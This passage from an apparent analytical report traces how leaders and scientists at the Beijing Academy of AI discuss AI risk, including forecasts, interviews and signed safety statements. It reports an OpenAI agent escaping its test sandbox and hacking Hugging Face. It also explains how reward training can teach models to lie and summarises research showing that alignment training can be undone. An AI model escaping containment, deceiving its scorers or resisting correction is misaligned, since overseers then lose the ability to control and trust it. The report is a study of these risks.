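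He also talked about how American export controls affect China's supply of chips, and about China's advantages in young entrepreneurs and data. An interview with a foreign newspaper is weak evidence of belief by itself, but his statements in this one match what he had already said in Chinese.

### 2025: the same curves, a different ending

In a long conversation with the business publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao at a technology conference in December 2025, Zhang mainly discussed AI's effect on work and did not mention extinction. According to TMTPost's *World Models Are Now a Strategic Battleground, Says Zhang Hongjiang* (2025), he said that earlier revolutions had destroyed particular jobs and created more, but that superintelligence is "fundamentally eliminating work itself". He also said that AI was improving exponentially while human intelligence grew slowly.

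Zhang used the same two curves in his 2024 keynote, where he said unemployment was not the most frightening part. This time he took the argument no further than unemployment, and his remedies changed accordingly. He discussed a basic income and investment accounts for children, which would let people share in the profits of technical progress but would not help against a machine that escapes human control. He also said that technical progress can be delayed but not halted.

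Much of the rest was about competition. Zhang thought that scaling had become less efficient than a few years before but was far from its limit, and that it had only begun for models trained to reason step by step. He was interested in world models, which predict how the physical world will behave and might let a robot do many kinds of work. He thought that general-purpose robots were still five to ten years away and that China had a bubble of robotics companies.

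Zhang spoke briefly about safety at the end. He said that as models learn to optimise for rewards, they may develop "lying behaviors". He did not explain the mechanism. In this kind of training, a program or a person scores the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. If a false answer fools the scorer, the training reinforces the behaviour that produced it, even though nobody wanted the model to lie. Zhang's remark is more specific than anything in the published account of the keynote, but it is a much smaller claim than a warning about extinction.

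In the interview, Zhang talked at length about superintelligence, by name, without saying that it might kill everyone. A reader who knew only his 2024 remarks would probably expect him to mention that risk whenever superintelligence came up. But one interview cannot show that he had stopped worrying, especially since Zhao's audience was investors and entrepreneurs and TMTPost chose what to print.

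### 2026: harm without malice

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped the sealed environment where the company was testing it and hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Zhang, in Singapore that September for the FutureChina Global Forum, told Yicai that AI had probably crossed some of the red lines he had signed up to in 2024. The section heading in the Chinese article omits the "probably". A hack clearly fits the red line on cyberattacks. The interview does not give enough detail to tell whether the agent also deceived people or sought power.

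Zhang was struck by the fact that the model's designers had meant no harm, rather than by the amount of damage. He divided the dangers of large models into misuse by bad people, malicious design, and unexpected damage by a model that is only working to complete its task, and he feared the last most. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026) translates him as saying that such a model can "design its own behaviors without realizing the risks involved".

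This is the closest Zhang has come to filling the gap in his 2024 argument. A more capable system could harm people without being hostile to them. If it can choose its own methods and its makers have not ruled out every harmful one, some of the methods it finds may do damage. Greater ability makes this worse because the system can find more methods and carry them further. The earlier remarks about deception and copying suggest how people might also fail to stop it. Zhang has never set out the whole argument in one place, and it still does not show that the damage would be severe enough to cause extinction.

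His explanation, that the model does not realise the risks, also has a weakness, because it implies that a cleverer model would be safer. A system can know that a method is dangerous to people and use it anyway if nothing in its goals counts against it. Zhang seems to recognise this, since he told Yicai that an AI with an IQ above 140 and a vast store of knowledge was a frightening prospect, and that general models' gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad worried him more than mathematicians' complaints about AI in their field.

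He also expected agents to gain longer memories and an ability that the Chinese article prints as "self-purification" (自我净化). This is almost certainly an error for "self-evolution" (自我进化), which sounds nearly the same and fits far better with his remark that it would bring greater risks. If so, he was still thinking about self-improvement two and a half years after the keynote.

Zhang said in the interview that national interests should give way in the face of risks to humanity's future survival, though the word "extinction" does not appear in either version. He called zero-sum thinking about AI short-sighted. He accepted that if one country stopped, another would catch up, and concluded that nobody could count on individual countries or companies to restrain themselves, so they would need international coordination and supervision.

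He thought this would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons. Satellites and seismic instruments can detect nuclear sites and tests, which mostly belong to a few states, whereas AI models are software made by many competing companies. His comparison holds for a finished model, which someone can copy without leaving much trace, but it holds less well for training one. Zhang himself had said in 2024 that developers were fighting over data centres and electricity, and a data centre that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide.

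### An investor's warning

Zhang joined the venture capital firm Source Code Capital as a partner in April 2017, according to the firm's *Dr. Hongjiang Zhang*. BAAI opened the following year. Bit Wise lists ByteDance among the firm's notable investments. When Zhang said that AI developers should spend more on safety, he was sitting next to the head of research at a company in which his firm had invested. If ByteDance had taken the suggestion seriously, it would have had to move money away from products. That is a real but modest cost, since Zhang asked for no law and named no company.

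His business interests may also help explain why he did not call for less computing power or fewer data centres in any of these talks. In the 2026 interview he denied that there was a bubble in AI infrastructure and compared data centres to nineteenth-century railways, which he said had taken at least as large a share of national income. He may well believe this, but it is also a convenient view for a technology investor. Similarly, his proposal for international supervision would require nothing of any one company until all of them had agreed.

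By then Zhang was no longer chairman of BAAI, and Huang held the post. Yicai Global writes that Zhang "still serves as its founding chairman", but this only means that he was the first chairman. In 2025 TMTPost introduced him only as an investor and a member of the American engineering academy. His later remarks show how a founder's views developed, but they do not commit the institute to anything. He may also have been freer to make them, since a sitting chairman of a state-backed laboratory would probably have found it harder to tell a Chinese newspaper that national interests, including China's, must give way.

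## Huang Tiejun's speeches and interviews since 2023

Huang Tiejun was BAAI's director when ChatGPT made AI risk a popular subject and has since become its chairman. His statements are less alarming than Zhang Hongjiang's. He has called AI scary and said that controlling it is unrealistic, but he usually concludes that people and machines will have to live together.

Huang's best-known remarks from 2023 to 2025 come from Chinese speeches and interviews translated by Logogram, which often gives the year but not the occasion. Chinese news outlets reported his June 2026 remarks with the date, the place and the question he was answering, so it is easier to check his current views than how they developed.

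### Why he finds AI frightening

Huang said AI is scary because "it learns pretty much everything under the sun" and runs thousands of times faster than people. The combination matters more than either part. A pocket calculator is much faster than a person but can only do sums, and a well-read person works slowly enough for others to watch and correct. A machine that was both broad and fast could act in almost any field before anyone had understood its previous action. At a thousand times human speed, it would do about nineteen years of work between weekly meetings of a safety committee that had to review it.

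In practice the gain would often be smaller, because much work depends on the speed of experiments, factories and other people. It would be largest for work that is only reading, writing and calculating, such as programming, hacking and much AI research.

In 2023 Huang pointed out that AI was already ahead of people in some ways. Its sensors could be more precise than human sense organs, and large language models had more general knowledge than any individual. These advantages are poor evidence of danger, since an encyclopaedia also contains more facts than any reader remembers. Like Zhang's two curves, Huang's account explains why people might fail to stop a harmful machine, but not why the machine would be harmful.

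### Bombs and fertiliser

Huang also divides AI risks into sudden and gradual ones, according to Logogram. His example of a sudden risk is the first atomic bomb, whose explosion quickly made people aware of the danger. His example of a gradual one is pollution from chemical fertiliser, which can do serious damage but is hard to measure. He counts the large amount of poor text from language models as a gradual risk.

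The distinction is useful because it covers both how fast a risk arrives and how people notice it. One bag of fertiliser improves a harvest and does almost no harm. The damage comes from the total used, years later and often downstream, so no single farmer has much reason to stop. Similarly, one bad machine-written article is merely dull, but millions can make it hard to find anything reliable.

Loss of control could be sudden or gradual. It would be sudden if a system improved itself very quickly and then resisted correction. It would be gradual if companies and governments handed one decision after another to machines that decided better than people, until nobody had the skill or authority to take those decisions back. The two could also combine if dependence built up slowly and people discovered it only when they tried to switch the system off.

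The atomic bomb is a misleadingly reassuring comparison for a sudden loss of control, because its first explosion was a desert test and governments then had decades to negotiate treaties. A complete loss of control might leave nobody able to respond, so useful warnings would have to come from smaller failures, such as the OpenAI agent's escape that alarmed Zhang in 2026. If control were lost gradually, each month would look much like the one before, so people would need to decide in advance what to measure and what result would make them stop. They might track how often staff overrule an AI's decisions, or whether a hospital could still run for a day without it.

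Huang has given a reason to doubt such measurements. In his 2026 interview about BAAI's Emu3 model, which Geopolitechs translated from The Intellectual, he said that any finite measurement gives only "a small window" into intelligence, and that the tests must change as systems become more complex. He was talking about measuring ability rather than danger, but the same problem applies to both.

### When he expects AGI

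Huang has continued to forecast AGI around 2045, although how he expects people to build it has changed greatly. In 2015 he had in mind analogue hardware modelled on the brain. In 2024 he said AGI would take twenty years and that the machines would be orders of magnitude faster than people, and asked, "What will be left for us to do?" (还要我们干什么？).

Huang seems to contradict this in the 2026 interview, where he says that AGI already exists "to a certain extent" because large models can pass the Turing test and do a wide variety of tasks better than many people can. But he adds that in the 1990s the term AGI also implied self-awareness, and he thinks that nobody has achieved this, or at least that the question is open.

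He gave another date that June, when he answered 24 questions from reporters at BAAI's annual conference. According to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he expected robots to reach the human level in everyday work within two or three years, if engineers could give them physical common sense and bring down their energy use. His dates are easier to compare when they stand next to what each one requires:

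| What the machine must do | When Huang expects it | When he said so |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the Turing test and handle many kinds of task | Already achieved | 2026 |
| Match people in everyday physical work | About 2028 or 2029 | June 2026 |
| Perceive as people do, do everything they can, and do it far faster | About 2044 | 2024 |
| Be aware of itself | No date | 2026 |

The forecast of 2044 now looks late beside the other dates, though they don't strictly contradict one another, because a robot that can clean a kitchen is still a long way from one that can do everything. If robots match people at daily work by 2029 and models already outdo many people at desk work, it is hard to see what would take another fifteen years. Huang doesn't expect progress to stall either. He told The Intellectual that only language data had reached its limit, and that scientific and physical data could keep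 models improving.

Huang had a reason to sound confident in that interview, since he was explaining a BAAI paper in *Nature* that supports the method he was praising. He probably did not mean 2045 as the date when AI becomes dangerous. A system could cause a catastrophe without being self-aware or able to do everything people can. He told the reporters in June that AI did not yet have consciousness in the narrow human sense but already behaved as if it had something similar.

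### Stronger shields

When asked in a mid-2025 interview whether it was contradictory to push for both more capable and safer AI, Huang replied that one shouldn't blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. He was playing on the Chinese word for contradiction, 矛盾, which, as Logogram explains, literally means "spear-shield". The word comes from an old story about a merchant who boasts that his spear can pierce anything and his shield can stop anything, but has no answer when a customer asks what happens when the spear strikes the shield.

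Huang's advice makes good sense when the danger comes from people misusing AI. A model that helps criminals find flaws in software can also help defenders find and repair them first. BAAI has made at least one defensive tool of this kind, an agent that identifies harmful proteins, which it released at the June 2026 conference, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体，图灵奖得主：2050机器智能将主宰世界* (2026).

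Using AI for defense makes less sense when the danger is the AI itself. Defenders would want help from the most capable system available, but that system would then be designing defenses against itself. They could use an older model they trusted more, but it might miss what the new one was doing. People still choose where the system runs and what it can access, and they can test it many times before letting it act. These advantages are greatest before the system can improve itself. Huang told reporters in 2026 that self-evolution was "feasible but not controllable" (可行但不可控), which implies that nobody yet has a defense against it.

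The advice also fits awkwardly with his support for the 2023 pause letter. Logogram suggests that a pause is more like a break in sharpening the spear than a blunting of it, and notes that Huang gave no sign of having changed his mind about it. It was reasonable to sign the letter and also ask for shields, because a pause and defensive work can complement each other. Suppose that a dangerous capability is two years away and an adequate defence is four years away. Doubling the speed of defensive work would close the gap, and so would a two-year pause in building more capable systems. Doubling the speed of both would still leave the defence late. It is harder to reconcile the letter with Huang's view in the interview that the right response is to speed up defence rather than slow capabilities.

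On another occasion, according to Logogram, Huang said that people should put as much into dealing with the risks of AI as into their enthusiasm for developing it. This is far more ambitious than the 10% or 15% that Zhang suggested for safety, though Huang doubted that it was realistic. His job also gives him a reason to keep advancing AI. According to *Huang Tiejun* (2025), by Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, he told the Beijing News in May 2025 that BAAI had to lead because otherwise nobody would recognise Beijing as an international centre of innovation. He may have made the remark about spears in the same interview, but the lab's short summary doesn't include it.

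### Did the pause letter delay GPT-5?

In the interview about spears and shields, Huang also claimed that OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 because of the pause letter. There was a little early evidence that could have suggested this. On 18 April 2023, less than a month after the letter, *GPT-5 Won't Be Available in Short Term, AI's Security Concerns Being Amplified* (Zhang, 2023) reported that the model would not arrive soon.

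But the letter asked for a pause of only six months, which would have ended in the autumn of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to its *GPT‑5 登場* (2025), more than two years after the letter and soon after Huang's remark. As Logogram points out, the company launched several major models in the meantime, including o1, which began the period of models that reason step by step. The letter was about any system more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name, so the absence of a model called GPT-5 proves very little. Logogram argues more convincingly that there were many signs OpenAI held back the name because it feared a modest improvement would disappoint people.

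Two years after signing the letter, Huang still defended it and even exaggerated its success, which would be odd if he had signed only to follow a fashion. His mistake also makes his preference for shields more puzzling. If he really believed that a letter had held back the world's leading developer for two years, he had good evidence that slowing capabilities can work.

### From managing AI to living with it

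In June 2023 Huang sounded fairly confident that people could cope with AI. *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), an English-language article in Science and Technology Daily, quotes him as saying that AI is a big challenge but that this doesn't mean people can't manage it. He argued that humans are also "unpredictable intelligent systems", and that societies manage them with ethics, laws and regulations.

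Three years later, Huang made nearly the same comparison but was much less reassuring. On 12 June 2026 he appeared at the BAAI conference in Beijing with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Agents had become one of the industry's main products by then, and Huang was asked how people could keep the risks within bounds and ensure that AI benefits them. China Youth Daily's *一场关于AI创新与未来的对话* (2026) reports that he called words like "control" and "ensure" unrealistic. He said that agents and people are both black boxes and should find a way to coexist. Sina Finance's *北大教授黄铁军* (2026) put the same remark about control in its headline that day, so it was probably not one reporter's mistake.

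The change may be smaller than it looks, since laws don't fully control people either, and China Youth Daily paraphrases Huang as saying that the answer lies in new forms of consensus and cooperation rather than complete control. But the comparison with people has a serious weakness in both versions. Law works among humans partly because no individual is much stronger than everyone else together, and because courts can punish offenders, who can't copy themselves. Huang finds AI scary because of its enormous speed and breadth, which are also reasons to expect that balance of power to fail.

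He also seems to have become more relaxed about building systems that nobody understands. In a 2021 paper, he, Liu and colleagues treated unexplained models as a source of danger and called for strict limits on the values built into AGI. In the Emu3 interview, he said that understanding should not be a precondition for building. He noted that the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature, and said that people who insisted on a complete theory first might not build AI in three hundred years. He said he had once thought that way but had "liberated" himself from it.

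Huang was discussing whether unexplained models count as real intelligence and good science, not whether they are safe, so he hasn't necessarily abandoned the earlier worry. The aeroplane example would be a poor argument about safety, though. Early crashes killed a few people and taught engineers how to prevent the next crash. That way of learning suits small, repeated dangers, but not the kind of sudden disaster that Huang compares to an atomic bomb, if the first one is large enough.

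Whitfield Diffie, an American cryptographer who also spoke at the conference, wanted much firmer guarantees. He argued that engineers should write a formal specification, then the program, and then prove mathematically that the program meets the specification. Huang's scepticism has some merit here, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial to people", and developers train large models on data instead of writing out their rules. But people have the most control over a self-improving system before they build it, since they can still decide not to. That was the point of the pause letter, and the reports of Huang's remarks in June 2026 do not show him returning to it.

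### Guardian, expander and child

Huang's hopes for AI are at least as large as his fears. According to Logogram, he has said that AGI's "core mission" is to be the "guardian" and "expander" of human civilisation. As guardian, it would help with problems such as climate change and help humanity to "transcend the limitations of the human body". As expander, it would go into space while people "watch over" the Earth.

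The reasoning is that machines are much better suited to space because, unlike people, they don't need air, food or protection from radiation. If machines went there and people stayed on Earth, the two would have less to fight over. Huang similarly told reporters in June 2026 that AI needs electricity and people need food, so they might coexist rationally.

The machines would have to begin on Earth, with mines, factories and power stations. Their need for electricity could easily lead to conflict over land, since the same field can grow rice or hold solar panels. The plan also contains nothing that would make the machines leave. If they did leave and prospered, they would soon control far more energy and material than the people on Earth. Those people's safety would then depend on the machines' continued goodwill, because a guardian strong enough to protect humanity from everything else would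 also be strong enough to harm it.

The theme of the 2026 conference was the relationship between people and AI, according to Economic Observer's *智源黄铁军* (2026). Huang described humans as the parents and AI as the child. He told Wang Jian that the two will have conflicts but can't be separated, and that the child can go out into space, which the parents can hardly do. He expected the two to coexist and merge (共存融合).

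The comparison with parents is more revealing than the one with guardians. Parents bring up a child without controlling the adult it becomes, which fits Huang's view that control is unrealistic. They also expect the child to outlive them and inherit what they have, and most consider this a good outcome. Huang's talk of merging recalls the hope in his 2015 article that humanity would join a greater evolution. But human children inherit much of their parents' nature and depend on them for years. An AI may do neither, and it may not care about the people who made it.

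Huang probably sees the replacement of humans as either a catastrophe or a succession, depending on how it happens. The paper he co-wrote in 2021 said an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic if people were unprepared for it. In his hopeful statements, machines take over the growth of civilisation, but people survive in a smaller role and perhaps become part of what follows. He has not said that human extinction would be acceptable, and he seems somewhat uneasy about the smaller role, since he has asked what would be left for people to do.

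Some people who worry about existential risk would consider even Huang's good outcome a disaster. If machines settled the rest of the universe while people stayed on Earth as caretakers with no say in what happened elsewhere, humanity would have lost most of its possible future, even though nobody had been killed. Huang and Zhang could therefore both warn about superintelligence while disagreeing about what they hope to save.

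### Warnings in Chinese, reassurance in English

Huang's statements in Chinese are useful whether or not he is sincere. Logogram argues that, for Chinese people with a moderate interest in AI, experts like him are among the most prominent domestic voices on how it may affect society. Such talks shape public opinion, which the government then has to deal with. A speech at a summit abroad might impress foreign diplomats but reach hardly anyone in China.

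Huang has given stronger warnings in Chinese than to foreigners, the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were meant for foreigners. He was speaking Chinese when he talked about a frightening machine and the atomic bomb, and when he called the hope of control "unrealistic". In English he told *Science and Technology Daily* that people could manage AI. A few weeks later, *Large models to be key infrastructure in future* (Cheng, 2023) reported his view that large models would become like water, electricity and coal, with government planning and the market as the main driving force. That *China Daily* interview contains no warning of catastrophe, although he had signed the pause letter that spring.

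Two articles are a small sample, and newspapers that present China to foreigners may prefer optimistic quotations. *China Daily* was also asking him about competition in the industry. The pause letter was in English and addressed to laboratories around the world, so he has expressed his concern outside China too.

Huang's remark about control is especially good evidence that he was not following a script. Science and Technology Daily had opened its 2023 article by saying that AI systems need to be safe and "controllable", which it called a general global sentiment. In 2026 Huang, the chairman of a state-backed laboratory, said publicly in Beijing that control was unrealistic. China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, printed the remark and reported that Wang Jian agreed with him.

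## The current director and the institute's safety and ethics scientists

Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director since February 2024, presented the institute's research at the June 2026 conference where Huang made his remark about control. According to *智源研究院院长王仲远：AI正从“预测Token”迈向“预测状态”* (贾, 2026), he said AI was moving from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the physical world. As director, Wang probably has more influence than Huang over what BAAI builds. When he talks about safety, he usually means robot accidents, such as spilling hot water or bringing a factory to a halt.

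### One question in forty-eight

Eight web searches under Wang's name, seven with added terms for safety or risk, found no warning from him about loss of control. Four long interviews published in 2026 better show what he and his interviewers prefer to discuss: 邱's *专访智源研究院院长王仲远* (2026), 界面新闻's *专访智源王仲远* (2026), and the November conversations in 东方财富网 and 贝壳财经. Only one of the 48 questions that open these interviews was about safety.

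| Interview | Opening questions | About safety | A danger Wang mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 邱, 15 June | 12 | 0 | A robot that cannot tell the real from the imaginary |
| 界面新闻, 17 June | 16 | 0 | The same |
| 东方财富网, 26 November | 12 | 0 | A network fault that makes a robot err and stops a production line |
| 贝壳财经, 30 November | 8 | 1 | A robot that gives an old person scalding water |

The count partly reflects what journalists asked. Reporters at the June conference asked Huang how people could control the risks of AI. But Wang brought up the scalding water himself while discussing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the journalist asked about safety only afterward. He could have brought up other dangers without being asked, too.

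His first two years in office are harder to judge, since all four interviews are from 2026. In March 2024, a month after he became director, BAAI helped hold a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Wang signed the resulting statement, which opposed systems that can improve themselves or deceive their makers, so he has endorsed a much stronger warning than any he gives in these interviews. Jiang (2024) reported in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* that he spoke that June at BAAI's annual conference, where the institute launched a set of open-source models and tools.

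### What Wang means by uncontrollable

Wang's main subject is the world model, which has to predict what an action will do to the physical world. His example is a cup of coffee and a capped bottle of water on a table. People know that knocking over the coffee will make a worse mess, so they handle it more carefully. Robots do not yet have this sense of consequences. He told 邱 that models that only generate video lack it too, because they will produce a herd of flying pigs, and that a robot with a brain like that might think it was Iron Man.

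贝壳财经 reports him as saying that robots without good predictions would bring "uncontrollable factors" (不可控因素) into factories and homes. "Uncontrollable" here refers to robots making mistakes, rather than to people being unable to correct them or switch them off. A better world model makes a clumsy robot safer, so for this problem capability research and safety research are largely the same work. But a system that resists correction could use a better world model to predict what people will do to stop it.

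Wang also compared a world model to the film character Doctor Strange, who looks at many possible futures and chooses the best one. Which future is best depends on the goal, so accurate predictions do not solve the problem of alignment. Wang did not discuss who would set the goal or what would happen if they set it badly.

Wang gives a good reason to worry about robots. He told 贝壳财经 that damage in the digital world can sometimes be repaired, whereas damage in the physical world may be completely irreversible. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because a program with no body can shut down a power station, and nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. Irreversibility is also the main reason people treat extinction as a special kind of risk, but Wang applies the idea only to a burn or a ruined production line.

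His choice of dangers may follow from his job. He told 界面新闻 that BAAI no longer researches pure language models and had handed this work to companies two years earlier. He may think those companies should now deal with the models' dangers. But BAAI still aims to build very general systems. In 凤凰网科技's *对话智源王仲远* (2026), he describes a path from language models through world models to "physical AGI", which could act in the real world as well as reason about it. Losing control of such a system would be more dangerous than losing control of a chatbot.

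Wang made one remark that could support building less dangerous machines. According to 东方财富网, he told reporters in November that many physical problems do not need a brain of Einstein's class, and that common sense, quick responses and being "safe and controllable" matter more. A fast, limited model that sorts parcels would have little ability to escape control. But he was mainly explaining why large models are too slow and expensive for factories, and he still wants a general world model for many uses.

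### A short timeline without much alarm

Wang used to think that AGI was forty or fifty years away. After ChatGPT's release, he shortened his estimate to four or five years from 2023, meaning 2027 or 2028. This is much sooner than Huang's estimate of 2044, though the two men define AGI differently.

Wang describes unease about people's place in the world. In 2023 he showed a class of third-graders how AI could write essays and solve mathematics problems, and a girl asked what children should learn if AI could do everything. He told 贝壳财经 that the question affected him deeply, and that wanting to ensure AI was used for good was one of his reasons for joining BAAI. He also wonders whether his generation will leave behind a better world or a more uncertain one. Huang has asked almost the same question as the girl, but he has also talked about atomic bombs.

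The difference is clearest on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design. When reporters asked Wang about fashionable terms in November, he gave this one as an example. He called it partly a buzzword and said the real problem behind it was how to use feedback to keep improving a model, much as people keep learning new skills. Zhang and Huang had both spoken of self-improvement as a danger, while Wang treated it as an ability that engineers have not yet achieved.

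He was not unusual in this. Self-evolving AI was one of the most discussed subjects at the June conference, according to 每日经济新闻's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续* (2026), and the panellists it quotes mostly debated how far the technology could go. Liu Zhiyuan, who once worked on BAAI projects, said that AI making AI was a sign of an advanced stage of technology, but that humans should still provide the driving force. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University doubted that a system could keep improving without feedback from users.

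BAAI has a practical reason to take the subject seriously. At the same conference it released AREX, an agent meant to help with every stage of research, from reading the literature to designing experiments and writing papers, according to 中国证券报's *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (2026). AREX is meant for science in general, which includes AI research, so if it designs good experiments, it could be used to improve its successor.

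Wang is more enthusiastic about openness. When 界面新闻 asked whether BAAI had had fierce internal arguments about its research, he said that it certainly had, and that openness was part of the institute's basic character. He was glad to share immature ideas. He did not mention the risk of misuse that Zhang raised about open models three months later, though sharing an immature idea is much safer than releasing a capable model.

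### Yang Yaodong and alignment that wears off

BAAI has had at least one senior scientist whose job is the safety of large language models (LLMs). A Berggruen Institute profile of Yaodong Yang, from his 2024–2025 fellowship there, gives his title as "Chief Scientist for LLM Safety" at BAAI. He is also an assistant professor at Peking University, which lists him as executive director of a centre for AI safety and governance. He led the alignment work on several Chinese models, including Baichuan2.

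Yang's research bears on whether developers can rely on alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), he, Ji Jiaming and other researchers studied what happens when someone trains an aligned model further. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then use far fewer examples to teach it to behave well. Yang and his colleagues argued mathematically that further training should weaken what the model learned from the small set much more than what it learned from the large one.

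They tested this by training models on good examples and then on bad ones. The good behaviour declined quickly at first, then more slowly as the models came close to their original behaviour. They called this tendency to return "elasticity", and it was stronger in larger models and in models trained on more text. If this pattern holds for even larger models, good behaviour could become easier to undo as models become more capable.

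The experiments show that a modest amount of further training can undo good behaviour, which is enough to cause trouble, especially with open models that anyone can retrain. They do not show a model deliberately resisting its trainers, as the word "resist" in the title might suggest. The models tested were much smaller than today's leading systems, and developers may find alignment training that lasts longer.

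Yang's work is a more useful contribution to safety than another general warning, because other researchers can repeat the tests and try to fix the problem. But it is weaker evidence of BAAI's views, because a scientist with several posts does not always speak for all of his employers, and Yang signed two statements of the International Dialogues under his Peking University title. His BAAI title does show that the institute was willing to make a senior scientist responsible for the safety of language models, even though Wang rarely talks about it.

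### Zeng Yi and the Beijing AI Principles

In May 2019, six months after it opened, BAAI issued the Beijing AI Principles with universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies. The fifteen principles cover research, use and governance. Most deal with subjects such as privacy, fairness and jobs, but the last, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research into the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Another calls for cooperation to avoid a harmful race to develop AI.

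The principle is notable for its date, because few public bodies were discussing superintelligence in 2019. But it requires very little. A laboratory could follow it by funding one researcher to study the risks while the rest of its staff built more powerful systems. The principle does not mention extinction or loss of control, and it sets no condition that a developer must meet before going further. Because it comes from a group of institutions, it is better evidence of what they could all accept than of what any one scientist feared.

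Zeng Yi led BAAI's research centre for AI ethics and safety in this early period. It is unclear when he left, but he had other titles by the time he gave his best-known warnings. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's June 2023 essay *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* includes a biography of him that lists five posts, none at BAAI. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi Zeng* (2025) doesn't mention BAAI either and describes him as the head of a separate Beijing institute for AI safety. He therefore gave his later warnings as a scientist at other institutions, including his call in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) to slow down rather than risk an irreversible disaster.

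Tang Jie, who worked on BAAI's early language models, signed a 2024 statement of the International Dialogues as chief scientist of Zhipu, so his signature may not reflect BAAI's views. It is unclear whether he spoke about catastrophic risk while he was at BAAI. It is also unclear whether Lin Yonghua, who has served as BAAI's chief engineer, has ever spoken about it.

### A quieter director's office

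BAAI's public warnings come mostly from its two chairmen, and research by Yang, who holds a safety post, adds technical evidence. The views of so few people do not show whether concern is common or rare among the institute's researchers, because journalists seldom interview junior staff about extinction.

The annual conference may give only a rough indication of how the institute's interest in AI risk has changed. The 2023 conference, held when Huang was director, had a particular focus on AI risks and ethics, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*, and its speakers included the prominent AI safety advocates Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The best-known guests since then have been the founders of model companies in 2024 and of a robot maker in 2025. World models led the agenda in 2026, but safety was still one of seven subjects listed for discussion in Barchart's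 *Unprecedented Global Momentum*, an announcement of that year's conference.

Wang told 每日经济新闻 that the changes reflected where the industry's attention had moved. This is plausible, since 2023 was the year of the pause letter and many AI conferences discussed risk. The choice of famous guests is also weak evidence of what some two hundred talks covered. Safety did become less prominent at the conferences, but that doesn't show that Wang pushed it aside.

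The directors' own words are better evidence of a change. As director, Huang put his name to the 2021 paper and the pause letter. Wang has also signed joint statements as director, but in his 2026 interviews he talks about the dangers of robots that do not understand the world well enough. Huang still gives the broader warnings as chairman, but they now come less often from the person who runs the institute's research.

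## Open letters and joint statements

Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter while he was BAAI's director, and Wang Zhongyuan signed his first joint statement on extreme risk a month after he took over. Unlike speeches and interviews, signed statements have a fixed text, so readers don't depend on a reporter's summary and can see which BAAI leaders accepted the same words. Most of the signatures are on statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS).

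| Statement | Date | Signers from BAAI, with their listed titles |
|---|---|---|
| Letter calling for a six-month pause | March 2023 | Huang (BAAI's director at the time) |
| One-sentence statement on extinction | May 2023 | None confirmed |
| IDAIS Oxford | October 2023 | Zhang (chairman) |
| IDAIS Beijing | March 2024 | Zhang (founding chairman), Huang (chairman), Wang (director), Yang Yaodong (Peking University) |
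| IDAIS Venice | September 2024 | Zhang (founding chairman), Wang (director), Yang (Peking University) |
| IDAIS Shanghai | July 2025 | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | September 2025 | Huang (chairman), and BAAI as an organisation |
| Call to prohibit superintelligence | October 2025 | None confirmed |
| IDAIS London | April 2026 | None confirmed |

The entry for the pause letter is based on Logogram's account and Huang's 2025 defence of the letter. The other names come from published lists of signatories. The lists for the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements come from a copy of the IDAIS website (2025). "None confirmed" means it is unclear whether any serving BAAI leader signed.

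The lists also help to date the change of chairman. Zhang Hongjiang was listed as "Chairman" in October 2023, but for the Beijing meeting of March 2024 he is listed as "Founding Chairman" and Huang as "Chairman". If those were their titles at the time, Zhang had probably stepped down before he gave his keynote on extinction two weeks later. But the website may have updated the titles afterwards, since it now lists Zhang as founding chairman for the Oxford meeting too.

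### A pause, a priority and a ban

The three open letters that were not about red lines asked for very different things. The pause letter, published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Developers did not adopt the proposal, as *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes, and today's systems are far more powerful than the original GPT-4. The letter asked more of laboratories close to that threshold than of those well below it, which could have signed without stopping any work.

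The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, asked for much less in its May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could sign it and still oppose every specific law or limit on research. The center's stated aim was to open up discussion and show how many experts take the most severe risks seriously.

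Zeng Yi signed both documents, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), an American research institute's collection of Chinese statements. His signatures do not represent BAAI. The collection omits BAAI's three leaders even though all of them signed the Beijing statement, so their absence means little. Even if Zhang did not sign the sentence on extinction, he probably did not object to it, since he signed a similar one at Oxford five months later.

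The October 2025 statement on superintelligence was the most demanding. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably" and strong public support. Unlike the pause, the ban would have no end date. Huang's signature would be particularly surprising because he hopes that AGI will one day be the guardian of human civilisation. He also now thinks control is unrealistic, so the first condition might never be met.

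### Oxford: a third of the research budget

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The organisers published the statement on 31 October, just before the British government's AI summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from a research centre at Berkeley, contains the text in English and Chinese and lists 19 signatories, of whom Zhang was the only one from BAAI.

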